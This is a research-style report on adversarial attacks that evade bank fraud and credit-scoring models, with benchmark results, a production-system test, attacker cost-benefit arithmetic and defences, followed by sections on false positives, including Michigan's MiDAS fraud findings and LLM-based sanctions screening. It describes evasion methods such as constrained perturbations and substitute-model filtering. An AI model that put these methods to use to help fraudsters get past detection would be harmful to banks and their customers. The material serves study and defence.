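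A feasibility rating measures how hard an attack is, not how many people want to carry it out, so it cannot replace the missing frequency. For example, throwing a rock at a car is highly feasible, but most people never do it.

The terms also depend on each other. An attacker who picks a blind junction raises the chance of a crash, and one who picks a fast road raises the severity too. Multiplying averages from ordinary driving would therefore understate the risk.

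Analysts should convert each impact speed into an injury risk before averaging, because averaging the speeds first can misstate severity. If half the impacts happen at 13 mph and half at 30 mph, the average risk of death is about 3.6%. At the average speed of 21.5 mph, the formula gives only 1.4%, because risk rises faster than speed.

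## How fraud and credit models are evaded

A fraudster can change only some fields of a payment or loan application, and the altered record still has to make sense, whereas someone altering a photograph can set any pixel to any brightness. Tests that ignore these limits can make a fraud or credit model look much weaker or much safer than it is. When researchers built the limits into an attack on a loan model, the number of valid records that evaded the model rose from about 4 to more than 2,800. On a set of online payments, nearly every attack failed once they locked the fields a fraudster cannot change. Most of this research uses public data, but in one live test a fraud-detection system automatically accepted 6 of 44 altered frauds.

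### What a fraudster can change

Each field in a financial record has a meaning that limits the values it can take. For example, a payment cannot be negative, and a card cannot be partly Visa and partly Mastercard. Attack algorithms designed for images often break such rules. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) ran three of these algorithms on loan applications without correcting for this. Between 2% and 87% of the resulting values were unrealistic, depending on the algorithm.

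Fields also have to agree with each other. For a loan of amount L, with a monthly interest rate r and a term of t months, the monthly instalment is:

instalment = L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

A $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. Suppose an attack algorithm lowers the loan amount to $9,000 and leaves the other fields alone. The instalment should now be $298.93, but the record still shows $332.14, so a lender's software could reject it before the model scores it. An algorithm that includes the formula for the instalment avoids this by recalculating it after each change.

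An attacker can change only some of a model's inputs. A borrower chooses how much to ask for and states their own income, but cannot edit a credit bureau's records. A payment fraudster often controls even less, because many of the model's inputs summarise the customer's earlier payments, such as the total spent over the past week. Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* that an algorithm that alters these summaries may produce a set that no real payment could create. In their model of online bank transfers, the attacker fully controls only the amount and the time.

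A feasible attack is an altered record that is still valid and changes only what the attacker can control.

Researchers do not always have a list of the rules that make a record valid. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, extracted rules automatically from three datasets on phishing websites, bank marketing and personal income. On the bank-marketing data, their best set of rules accepted 88% of genuine records and caught 75% of the records the researchers had made inconsistent.

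A further experiment used 11 phishing webpages to test whether altered records could be turned back into real objects. At best, about 55% became working pages that evaded the detector. Adding the extracted rules worked no better than changing as few fields as possible, because the rules missed subtle links between fields. A record can therefore pass a validity check even if nobody could create it in practice.

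### Accuracy, recall and PR-AUC

Because fraud is rare, a fraud model can be right almost all the time without catching any. *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a public dataset of 284,807 European card payments from two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. A model that approved every payment would be 99.8% accurate.

Recall and precision are more informative than accuracy. Recall is the share of frauds that the model catches, so it falls as false negatives rise. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. Fok and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model, which adds up weighted fields and converts the total into a probability. The attack left the model's accuracy at 0.99 but cut its recall from 0.92 to 0.56, so it missed 44% of frauds instead of 8%. Of the 36 altered frauds that evaded this model, 34 also evaded a random forest, which combines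 the votes of many decision trees.

This experiment shows that a model can have high accuracy and still miss fraud, but it does not show that the attack was feasible. The algorithm changed all 30 fields, and 28 are anonymised mixtures of the original data. Without the original data, nobody can tell whether a real payment could produce the altered values.

Precision and recall both depend on the bank's alert threshold. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines them across all thresholds. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the same as the share of frauds in the data, which is 0.0017 for these card payments. A PR-AUC of 0.3 is far better than chance on this dataset but only a little better on one where a fifth of the records are positive.

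### How the test changes the result

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, tested the same models under several sets of rules to see how much the rules affect the results. They used four public datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Fraud or default | What a valid record must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD, the card payments in *Foe for Fraud* | 284,807 | 0.17% | No usable rules, because most fields are anonymised |
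| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | One category per field; no negative amounts or counts |
| Lending Club, loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | The instalment formula; no more open accounts than total accounts; one loan term |
| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | One category per field; amounts and locations within range |

They trained three types of model on a tenth of each dataset: a small neural network, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees and is common in commercial fraud detection), and an ensemble that averaged the fraud probabilities from the neural network, XGBoost and logistic regression.

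The main attack was a white-box attack on the neural network. It took ten steps and could change each field by at most 0.1 on a standardised scale, on which 1 is the standard deviation of a numerical field. The researchers ran it under four protocols:

- **Unconstrained:** the attack can produce any values within the limit.
- **Filtered afterwards:** the researchers take the unconstrained results and discard the invalid records.
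- **Constrained:** the attack repairs the record after every step, for example by recalculating the instalment.
- **Constrained with locked fields:** the attack repairs the record and also leaves alone every field that the attacker could not control.

The table shows how many altered records were valid and changed the neural network's prediction, averaged over three runs. CCFD is missing because it has no validity rules to test.

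| Dataset | Filtered afterwards | Constrained | Constrained with locked fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the Lending Club loans, the model's PR-AUC was 0.308 without an attack and 0.306 under attack once the researchers had removed the invalid records. This filtering made the model look safer than it was, because this particular attack was bad at producing valid records. When the attack recalculated the instalment as it went, thousands of valid records changed the prediction, and the PR-AUC fell to 0.105. That is about half what a random ranking would score, so the model tended to rank borrowers who would default as safer than those who would repay.

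Locking fields raised the number of valid records from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3 without making the attack more powerful. About 73% of the successful records were valid before the researchers locked any fields, which implies about 2,830 successes in total, almost the same as afterwards. The repair step enforced the instalment formula but not every other rule. Locking probably helped because it stopped the attack from breaking rules about fields such as the number of open accounts.

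Locking fields had the opposite effect on IEEE-CIS. The attack could no longer alter many of the fields the model relied on, and the number of valid successes fell from 93.7 to 4.3. The PR-AUC was 0.412, close to the 0.433 without an attack. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the danger depends on how much the fields an attacker can change overlap with those the model relies on. They were deliberately conservative in choosing which fields to lock, so a fraudster who could influence more of them might do better.

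Unconstrained attacks can make a model look more vulnerable than it is. On the Sparkov dataset, one such attack cut the neural network's PR-AUC from 0.626 to 0.005 but produced no valid records. Under an attack with constraints and locked fields, the PR-AUC was 0.501.

*FraudBench* counts any changed prediction, so these counts would include honest applicants whom the model newly marks as risky, as well as missed frauds. The tests may also understate what an attacker could do by changing categories. A change of 0.1 is too small to turn one category into another, so the repair step always restores the original, whereas a real applicant can choose a different loan term.

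### Choosing between models

The protocol can also change which model looks safest. Zeng and colleagues compared all three model types using Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC under the unconstrained attack and XGBoost the lowest, but filtering reversed their order. On the loan data, the best model changed from XGBoost to the ensemble.

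Neither ranking shows which model would best withstand a feasible attack, because the researchers did not build the constraints into Square Attack. Measured robustness also depends on the attack used. On CCFD, XGBoost had a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack but only 0.002 under HopSkipJump, another black-box attack. A bank that tested this model only with Square Attack would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

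*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on tree models using Lending Club loans. The altered loans had to obey rules about how their fields relate to each other. XGBoost's recall fell from 67.9% to 10.3%, and a random forest's from 64.6% to 27.5%. The attack searched for changes by repeatedly checking the model's output, so it works on decision trees, which have no gradients to follow.

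The study mainly examined tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on large numbers of artificial tables so that a lender can use one without training it on the lender's own loans. The lender supplies up to 10,000 past cases as context, which the model uses to classify new applications. The two models it tested, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, were no safer than XGBoost. Recall fell from 59.7% to 9.0% for TabPFNv2 and from 59.6% to 10.2% for TabICL.

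The success of transfer attacks between copies of TabPFNv2 depended heavily on what the attacker knew. Recall was 9.2% when the attacker had the same context as the lender, 32.6% when they had different loans from the same source, and 46.0% when they had only a tenth of the lender's context. Results also varied widely with the choice of substitute model. Records designed on the neural network VIME cut XGBoost's recall to 10.2%, as low as a direct attack did, while records designed on STG, another neural network, left it at 58.5%. An attacker who could not test the result would not know in advance which substitute would work.

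### Tests on bank data

Few researchers have tested these attacks on real bank data. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which presents an attack that learns by trial and error, reports only a handful of studies of such attacks on card-fraud detection and notes that the main ones target the same system, Banksealer.

Carminati and colleagues tested Banksealer, which a bank was then using, and five other detectors. They had about a million genuine transfers from a large banking group but no real frauds, so they created artificial frauds with the help of banking specialists. In the black-box test, the simulated attacker knew nothing about the detector but had an older set of bank transactions and a month of each victim's payment history. The attacker used a substitute model to discard transfers that seemed likely to raise an alert.

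The ranges in the table cover three patterns of theft, from 20 smaller transfers per customer to 5 larger ones. The second column gives each detector's miss rate on artificial frauds that were not designed to evade it.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Evasive frauds missed | Attacked customers for whom it flagged at least one fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
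| XGBoost | 6% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Detector retrained on analysts' feedback | 10% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer | 88% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

The random forest gives the clearest evidence of harm from evasion, because it caught nearly all the ordinary frauds but missed most of the evasive ones. Banksealer's results are much weaker evidence, since it already missed 88% of ordinary artificial frauds. This was partly because the researchers kept the bank's settings for Banksealer but tuned the other detectors to the data.

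A detector can miss most fraudulent transfers and still discover most attacks. When the attacker aimed for 20 transfers per customer, the substitute model let about 12 through, and the random forest missed 63% of those. If its errors had been independent, it would have missed all 12 for only about 0.4% of customers. It missed every transfer for 7% of customers, so its errors were clustered. A single alert gives the bank a chance to stop the remaining transfers, much as a car needs to recognise a stop sign only once to remember it.

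Knowing more about the detector did not help attackers much until they knew everything about it. An attacker with full knowledge could test each transfer on an exact copy of the detector and submit only those that passed, so none raised an alert. Few outsiders could do this, but a bank intern who had collected the information could, for example.

Frauds that a bank never discovers can also affect its later models. *AdvBench* (Biarese, 2023) simulated attacks on five types of bank fraud-detection model, each retrained every two weeks. Each missed fraud entered the next round of training labelled as a legitimate payment, which could teach the model to accept similar frauds.

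Cartella and colleagues provide the evidence closest to real use, from laboratory attacks on an XGBoost model trained on a public set of 1,000 German loan applications. Standard attack algorithms failed every time because they stopped once the estimated risk fell below 50%, while the lender's threshold was 19%. After the researchers corrected the stopping point, the attacks succeeded on every application, even when there were fields the attacker could not change and only realistic values were allowed.

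The researchers then submitted 44 altered frauds, designed on a substitute model, to a production system. The system gave 35 of them lower risk scores than their originals, but automatically accepted only 6 of the 44, or 13.6%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 27%. For confidentiality, the researchers disclose nothing else about the system, including whether it would have accepted any of the original frauds.

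The attack's success rate fell from 100% in the laboratory to 13.6% against the production system, so a perfect laboratory score is a poor forecast of success in production. The drop does not measure the benefit of using a production system, because the data and the attacker's access also changed. The six successful attacks matter because the accepted payments also skipped the human check.

### The attacker's cost and gain

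A fraudster does not need a high success rate to make a profit. The expected profit from one attempt is:

profit = chance of success × amount gained − cost of the attempt

Suppose, as an invented example, that an attempt costs $50 in stolen data and other expenses and gains $500 if it succeeds. Attempts are then profitable on average if more than 10% succeed. At the 13.6% rate in the live test, the fraudster would make an average of $18 per attempt. A defence that halved the rate would turn this into an average loss of $16, even though about 7% of attempts would still succeed.

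Most researchers measure the attacker's effort only indirectly. The limit of 0.1 in *FraudBench* treats equal changes on the standardised scale as equally difficult, even though asking for a slightly smaller loan costs nothing while faking proof of a higher income may cost a lot. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and call for limits based on money. Ben-Tov and colleagues count how many fields an attack changes and by how much, but do not estimate what the changes would cost. Their successful attacks changed 15% to 30% of the fields on average.

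To account for the risk that a reviewer would notice the changes, Cartella and colleagues assumed that staff would look at 10 of the 20 fields in a loan application and penalised changes to those fields. This cut the number of such changes by 64% for one algorithm. With some fields locked, the three algorithms still changed about two to five of the checked fields per application. A reviewer could still have noticed these changes, but the researchers did not test this with real reviewers.

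The simulations with bank data come closest to comparing attackers' costs and gains. In the black-box tests by Carminati and colleagues, attackers obtained between 8% and 67% of the money they aimed for, depending on the detector and the pattern of theft. They fell short partly because evading detection with the substitute model meant abandoning 30% to 50% of their planned transfers. The figures do not subtract the cost of breaking into accounts or of obtaining the older bank data, which the researchers consider the hardest requirement to meet. Two years earlier, *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) had also examined the cost and effort of attacking Banksealer.

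Attacks with a high evasion rate may still gain little money. Biarese found that attacks using a model's gradients produced transfers more likely to evade the bank's detector, but stole far less money than attacks using only a model's decisions. The gradient attacks stole about as much only when the attacker had full knowledge of the bank's system.

### What the defences achieved

In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples and add them to the training data with the correct labels. Zeng and colleagues compared this defence with an input check that pulled extreme values back to within three standard deviations of the average. They also compared it with the ensemble, but they treat that as a comparison between models because the ensemble replaces the neural network. The table gives the PR-AUC under attack, with constraints and locked fields on every dataset except CCFD.

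| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Input check | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training clearly helped on the loan data, where the defended model did as well under attack as the undefended one did without an attack. The gains on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov were smaller but still exceeded the standard deviation across the three runs. The CCFD results are much less certain because the test set contained only about ten frauds.

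The input check failed because it targeted extreme values, which an attack that moves each field by a tenth of a standard deviation rarely produces. Genuine frauds sometimes contain extreme values, so pulling them back may have removed useful evidence. A check that recalculated the instalment would have stopped almost every record from the unconstrained attack on the loans, but none from the attack that kept the instalment correct.

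Combining models did not reliably help either. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, the ensemble did much worse than the neural network alone. In *Foe for Fraud*, most of the records that evaded one model also evaded another trained on the same data, and an ensemble gives little protection when its members make the same mistakes.

Djilani and colleagues show how much the effect of adversarial training varies between models. For the two foundation models, they used a version that alters the example cases in the context and leaves the model unchanged. The table gives recall on Lending Club loans.

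| Model | Under attack, undefended | Under attack, after training | No attack, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 5.6% | 69.9% | 74.5% |
| RLN | 0.0% | 63.0% | 70.3% |
| TabPFNv2 | 9.0% | 41.2% | 60.4% |
| TabICL | 10.2% | 39.6% | 60.3% |
| VIME | 2.8% | 10.2% | 65.1% |
| STG | 52.6% | 13.4% | 16.7% |
| TabNet | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |

Training greatly improved TabTransformer and RLN but badly damaged STG, which had been the most resistant model. TabNet no longer identified any risky loans, with or without an attack. A lender would have to test the finished model on both ordinary and altered applications. The lender would also need to check precision, because a model can raise its recall simply by marking more people as risky.

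How well the defence works also depends on the attack used in training. When Djilani and colleagues trained TabPFNv2's context against a weaker, gradient-based attack, the model's recall was 42.0% under that attack but 14.7% under a stronger one that added a search. Lunghi and colleagues warn that training against one type of change typically does not protect against others and can make a model less accurate on ordinary payments. A bank that faces few such attacks may therefore lose more from the defence than it gains.

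### What public data cannot show

Public datasets let researchers repeat each other's tests, but they contain only a model's input records and leave out the rules, customer checks and analysts that surround the model in a deployed system. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest that the complexity of real systems could make attacks harder, and leave the question to future research.

Extra layers of screening do not necessarily work independently. Analysts usually see only alerts, so a payment that fools the model can also get past them. To measure the layers' combined effect, researchers would need to follow altered payments through a whole system and record where each one stopped.

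*FraudBench* treats every record as a separate case, whereas a bank sees a sequence of payments. A slightly altered payment may look normal alone but suspicious as the fifth that day. Customers' habits also change, and banks retrain their models to keep up, so an attack that works on a fixed dataset may stop working a month later. It may instead work better if frauds the bank missed earlier are labelled as legitimate payments in the new training data.

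The data are limited. CCFD covers two days in 2013, and Sparkov is simulated. The Lending Club records show which borrowers defaulted, but default is not necessarily fraud, since a borrower may stop paying after losing a job. In real payment data, undiscovered fraud is labelled as honest payment, so a test cannot count it as a miss. If fraudsters already use evasion successfully, their best attempts are the most likely to be mislabelled.

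The tests also do not show how often fraudsters use such methods. *FraudBench* cites an estimate of $33.41 billion for global card fraud losses in 2024, but that total does not measure how much was lost to fraud designed to get past a model. A bank could learn more by checking whether the frauds that customers later reported had scores clustered just below its alert threshold. Such a cluster would give investigators specific cases to examine, though it would not prove deliberate evasion.

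## Honest people flagged as fraudsters

Most of the people a fraud model flags can be honest even if the model is right more than 99% of the time, because honest payments vastly outnumber fraudulent ones. The harm from a wrong flag depends on what happens next. A customer can confirm a payment by text message in a few seconds. In Michigan, however, a state computer system turned its flags directly into findings of fraud, and the state later reversed 85% of the findings made without human involvement.

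### Why most alerts can be wrong

Imagine a bank that processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. Its model catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest payments:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 2,000 × 80% | 1,600 |
| Honest payments flagged | 998,000 × 0.5% | 4,990 |
| Total alerts | 1,600 + 4,990 | 6,590 |
| Share of alerts that are fraud | 1,600 / 6,590 | 24% |

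About three alerts in four concern an honest payment, although the model classifies 99.5% of all payments correctly.

When fraud is rarer, a smaller share of the model's alerts is correct. If only 500 of the million payments were fraudulent, the same model would catch 400 frauds and flag almost 5,000 honest payments, so only 7% of its alerts would be correct. With 2,000 frauds, the bank would have to cut the model's false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.16% for half of the alerts to be correct.

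At a false-alert rate of 0.5%, a customer who makes 300 honest payments a year can expect 1.5 false alerts a year and, if the errors are independent, has a 78% chance of at least one. In practice, false alerts tend to go repeatedly to people whose habits the model scores as unusual, while many other customers never receive an alert.

### Three routes to a false positive

Screening models most often flag honest people because honest behaviour can look like fraud. Someone who buys an expensive laptop in a foreign city at midnight leaves much the same record as a thief with a stolen card. This cause of false flags requires no attacker and has the most evidence.

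Evasion can harm honest customers indirectly, by leading a bank to tighten its alert threshold. Suppose fraudsters learn to evade the model above, so that it catches only 1,200 of the 2,000 frauds. The bank lowers the score that triggers an alert until the model catches 1,600 again, which raises the share of honest payments flagged from 0.5% to 1.5%. The bank now flags 14,970 honest payments, 9,980 more than before, to catch 400 more frauds. The trade-off is well established, but there is little public evidence of how often banks tighten thresholds because of evasion.

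An attacker might also want honest people flagged. They could send a victim money from accounts already linked to fraud, or report honest purchases at a rival's shop as fraudulent so that the bank's next model flags the shop's customers. The second method is a form of data poisoning, the corruption of the data a model is trained on.

Evidence for deliberate attacks of this kind is limited. Lunghi and colleagues warn that false positives could be used to deny honest users a service, but they don't record a case of it. Biarese's simulations corrupted the training data by labelling frauds as honest payments, not by labelling honest payments as frauds.

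### From a declined card to an accusation

The same false positive can lead to very different outcomes:

| Outcome | Immediate harm | What can make it worse | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined payment | A purchase fails | The payment is urgent, such as rent or medicine | Confirm the payment or use another card |
| Frozen account | The customer cannot use their money | It is their only account, or wages are due | Send documents and wait for a review |
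| Closed account | The customer has to find another bank | Other banks can see a fraud marker | Complain, or apply elsewhere |
| Formal accusation | Demands for repayment and penalties | Deadlines pass before the person finds out | Appeal, then go to court |

How long an outcome lasts can matter as much as its type. A customer locked out of their only account for two weeks may be harmed more than one who has a spare account closed.

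Suppose 4,700 of the 4,990 wrongly flagged payments lead to a text message, 280 to a two-day freeze and 10 to a closed account. If the bank instead froze the account in all 4,990 cases, the harm would be far greater, but the model's false positive rate would be the same.

Reliable public data on wrongful declines and account closures is scarce, partly because banks cannot easily count their own mistakes. If a customer whose card is declined pays with another bank's card instead, the first bank may never learn that the purchase was legitimate.

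### Names that resemble a sanctioned name

Banks must not handle payments for people or organisations under sanctions, so they compare customers' details with official lists. Many use "fuzzy" matching, which scores how similar two pieces of text are and raises an alert when the score exceeds a set threshold. The authorities can penalise a bank that misses a match, while a false match delays an honest customer and takes up staff time.

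One common fuzzy-matching method counts the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into another. Allen and Hatfield (2025) show its weakness with an example in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. "NPC International" and "NVC International" are different companies, but their names differ by one character in 17, so they are 94% similar. "N.P.C. Int'l" is the same company as "NPC International", but the two names are 12 changes apart and only 29% similar. With a threshold of 80%, a search for "NPC International" would flag "NVC International" and miss "N.P.C. Int'l".

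Allen and Hatfield tested whether large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, do better than fuzzy methods. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the US sanctions lists and paired each with an identical copy, a variation with the same meaning, a similar name or address belonging to someone else, and an unrelated one. Both types of system scored each pair from 0 to 100.

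Across thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the true matches. Smaller language models produced 80% fewer false positives. The fuzzy method was helped by cleaned-up text, with common abbreviations such as "Ltd" already spelled out.

The larger language models took almost half a second per comparison, while the fuzzy methods took about 0.007 seconds for all 400 comparisons in a speed test. The researchers therefore also tried using a language model only when the fuzzy score fell between 45 and 98, which cut the running time by 45% with almost no change in accuracy.

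These results do not give a false-alert rate for real banks, because half of the test pairs were true matches, whereas almost no ordinary payments involve a sanctioned party. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 payments in a million do, and that fuzzy matching flags all 10 along with 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 honest payments. Cutting those false alerts by 92% would spare about 9,200 honest payments but leave about 800 flagged, or 80 for every true match.

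The study also left out the names of individuals, because judging different spellings of the same spoken name was beyond its scope. Its test data came from ten countries that mainly use the Roman alphabet, while the most common original languages on the US lists include Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The results are therefore weak evidence about people whose transliterated names resemble listed ones. Such a person may set off an alert with every new bank or international transfer.

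### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The best-documented case of honest people being flagged as fraudsters involves MiDAS, a computer system that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used from October 2013 to August 2015 to decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud.

MiDAS followed fixed rules called logic trees. It was not a brittle machine-learning model, and nobody attacked it. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The case is evidence of how severe the harm from automated false positives can be, but not of how often attackers cause them.

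According to the District Court, a fully automated case went through these steps:

1. MiDAS found a discrepancy, such as a difference between the wages an employer reported and what the claimant had said.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire.
3. If the claimant did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it found that they had committed fraud. Certain answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also said they had not meant to give false information.
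4. It sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment, then began seizing tax refunds. The agency could also take money from wages.

Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS could not assess it. The system treated a claimant's failure to answer the questionnaire as proof of intent, and the questionnaire did not warn claimants of this.

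Some of the discrepancies came from the system's own arithmetic. The plaintiffs' complaint, which the same court summarised in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, describes "income spreading", in which MiDAS divided a person's earnings over a quarter equally among its weeks. Suppose someone earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses their job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. MiDAS would spread the $6,000 over 13 weeks and assign them an income of about $462 in every week, including the seven in which they truthfully reported earning nothing. Anyone who loses a job partway through a quarter has uneven earnings, so this method was likely to produce errors for the people the agency served.

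Stephen Geskey, who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against using the logic trees to find fraud and that the agency did not follow his advice, according to the District Court's 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. The director had the automatic decisions switched off in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. In November 2015, the US Department of Labor formally concluded that the automatic decisions had violated federal rules.

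### How many findings were wrong

The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, involving 49,910 people. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

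The state reversed 43,928 fraud findings, or about 70%, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. News reports such as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) often give an error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

The 85% figure is the share of MiDAS's fraud findings that were wrong. Calculating the share of honest claimants it accused would require knowing how many honest claims it checked. MiDAS's findings were not much less reliable than the invented bank's alerts, 76% of which are wrong. The bank's customers suffer much less because an alert there starts an inquiry, while MiDAS used its flags to decide cases.

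Some people still owed money after a reversal. The Talent Investment Agency reports that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In others, the agency found that people had not earned the wages in question during the weeks they claimed for. In an interim statement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reports that 72% of the first 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement concerned averaged quarterly wages. The two statements cover different cases, so the share of people who had been paid correctly remains unclear.

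A wrong finding of intent could multiply the debt by five, even for people who had been overpaid. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

The agency itself says that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). Some also faced criminal charges, Government Technology reports. In their federal complaint, the plaintiffs alleged that the accusations had caused an eviction and a bankruptcy, but the court had not yet tested these claims.

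### Why appeals corrected so few errors

Formally, the accused had good protection. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, they could ask the agency to reconsider, then go to an administrative law judge, an appeals commission and finally the state courts.

A state audit found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed on appeal, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The other 92% include cases that judges dismissed, modified or sent back to the agency, so not all were outright wins for the people who appealed.

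But few people appealed. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, while 62,784 were never appealed, so only about 7% of the findings went through the process most likely to correct them.

Many people did not know they had anything to appeal. MiDAS posted notices to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked, or sent letters to old addresses. The District Court found that many learned of the debt only after the 30 days to appeal had passed, and that the notices did not mention the right to appeal late for a good reason. A second audit criticised the agency for not properly explaining why it had accused people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

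The agency sometimes took money from people who had appealed on time. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested before the deadline, but the agency seized his tax refund the following June, while his case was still unresolved. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and had hidden nothing, and it later returned the money. This account comes from the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), which held that people in his position could sue the state for damages.

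In 2023, however, the Sixth Circuit ruled that the four remaining plaintiffs in the federal case could not hold two of the agency's supervisors personally liable. It reasoned that these plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before the state took anything from them, and that no earlier case clearly made such a procedure unlawful. The judges did not decide whether the notices were good enough, so the ruling does not show that the procedure corrected most of its errors.

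### Who pays for a false positive

The state agreed to refund more than $20.8 million after its review. Bauserman's lawsuit led to a further $20 million settlement, which a judge approved in January 2024, more than eight years after he sued (Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024)). About 3,200 people shared it, and their lawyer said all of them would recover more than they had lost, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). Those 3,200 are about 8% of the people the agency says were wrongly accused. The settlement covered people who had paid money or lost a tax refund without a chance to be heard, so it did not compensate those who had faced only the accusation and the debt.

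Until the refunds came, the accused bore almost all the harm from the errors, and the agency had little financial reason to look for mistakes. According to the plaintiffs' complaint, an agency fund grew by about $152 million between late 2012 and October 2016, though the complaint does not show how much of this came from wrong findings. Banks have a weaker form of the same incentive. They may have to cover the losses from a missed fraud or pay a penalty for a missed sanctions match, while a false alert mostly inconveniences the customer.

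Gilman (2026) discusses Michigan's MiDAS alongside the Dutch child benefit scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which governments also wrongly pursued large numbers of benefit recipients.

Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on computer-identified discrepancies and has launched a new unemployment system, described in CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system*. Human review helps but is not enough by itself, since 44% of fraud findings in cases that went to an investigator were still reversed. The cases sent to investigators may have differed from the rest, so the gap between 44% and 85% does not measure how many errors the investigators prevented.

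One reason for the investigators' errors may be that staff could use the same logic trees as the computer. The agency's consultants had recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed, but also that the examiner get a manager's approval before rejecting one. Under that rule, accepting the computer's decision would have been less work than clearing the person it had flagged.

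## Putting a cost on screening errors

A bank can compare missed fraud with wrongly flagged customers by assigning a dollar cost to each. For the hypothetical bank in the previous section, an attack on the fraud model nearly doubles the combined cost of these errors, although the model's accuracy falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The cheapest response is to leave the alert threshold unchanged if each false alarm costs $10, but to tighten it if each costs less than about $6.

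### When to flag a payment

A cost matrix lists the cost of each combination of decision and truth. In a simple version, a missed fraud costs the amount of the payment, A, a false alarm costs a fixed sum, c, and correct decisions cost nothing. With A = $150 and c = $10, the matrix is:

| Decision | The payment is fraud | The payment is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flag it | $0 | $10 |
| Let it through | $150 | $0 |

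Suppose the model gives a payment a probability p of being fraudulent. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × A. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, because the bank pays for a false alarm only if the payment is honest. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

p × A > (1 − p) × c

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > c / (A + c)

This bank's threshold is 10/160, or 6.25%. At that point the bank is willing to disturb 15 honest customers to stop one fraud, so even a well-set threshold produces many false alarms.

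If investigating a real fraud also costs c, flagging saves money only when p × A exceeds c, so the threshold becomes c/A. For a $150 payment, that is 6.7%, almost the same as before. The difference matters for small payments, since a $10 investigation of an $8 payment loses money even when the payment is certainly fraudulent.

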